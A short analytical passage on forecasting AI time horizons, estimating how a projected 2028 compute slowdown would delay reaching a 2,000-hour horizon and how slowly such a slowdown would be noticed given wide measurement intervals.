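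Nobody can score these delays yet, since OpenAI's projected slowdown doesn't begin until about 2028. Starting from a 27-hour horizon in November 2026, the current trend reaches a one-year horizon of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. If compute growth halves at the beginning of 2028 and the doubling time goes from 3.6 to 7.2 months, it takes about 31 months, a delay of about nine months. Someone who relied on the trend alone would also be slow to notice the slowdown. Seven months after the change, the measured horizon would be half of what the old trend predicted, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was wide enough to hide a gap of nearly that size.
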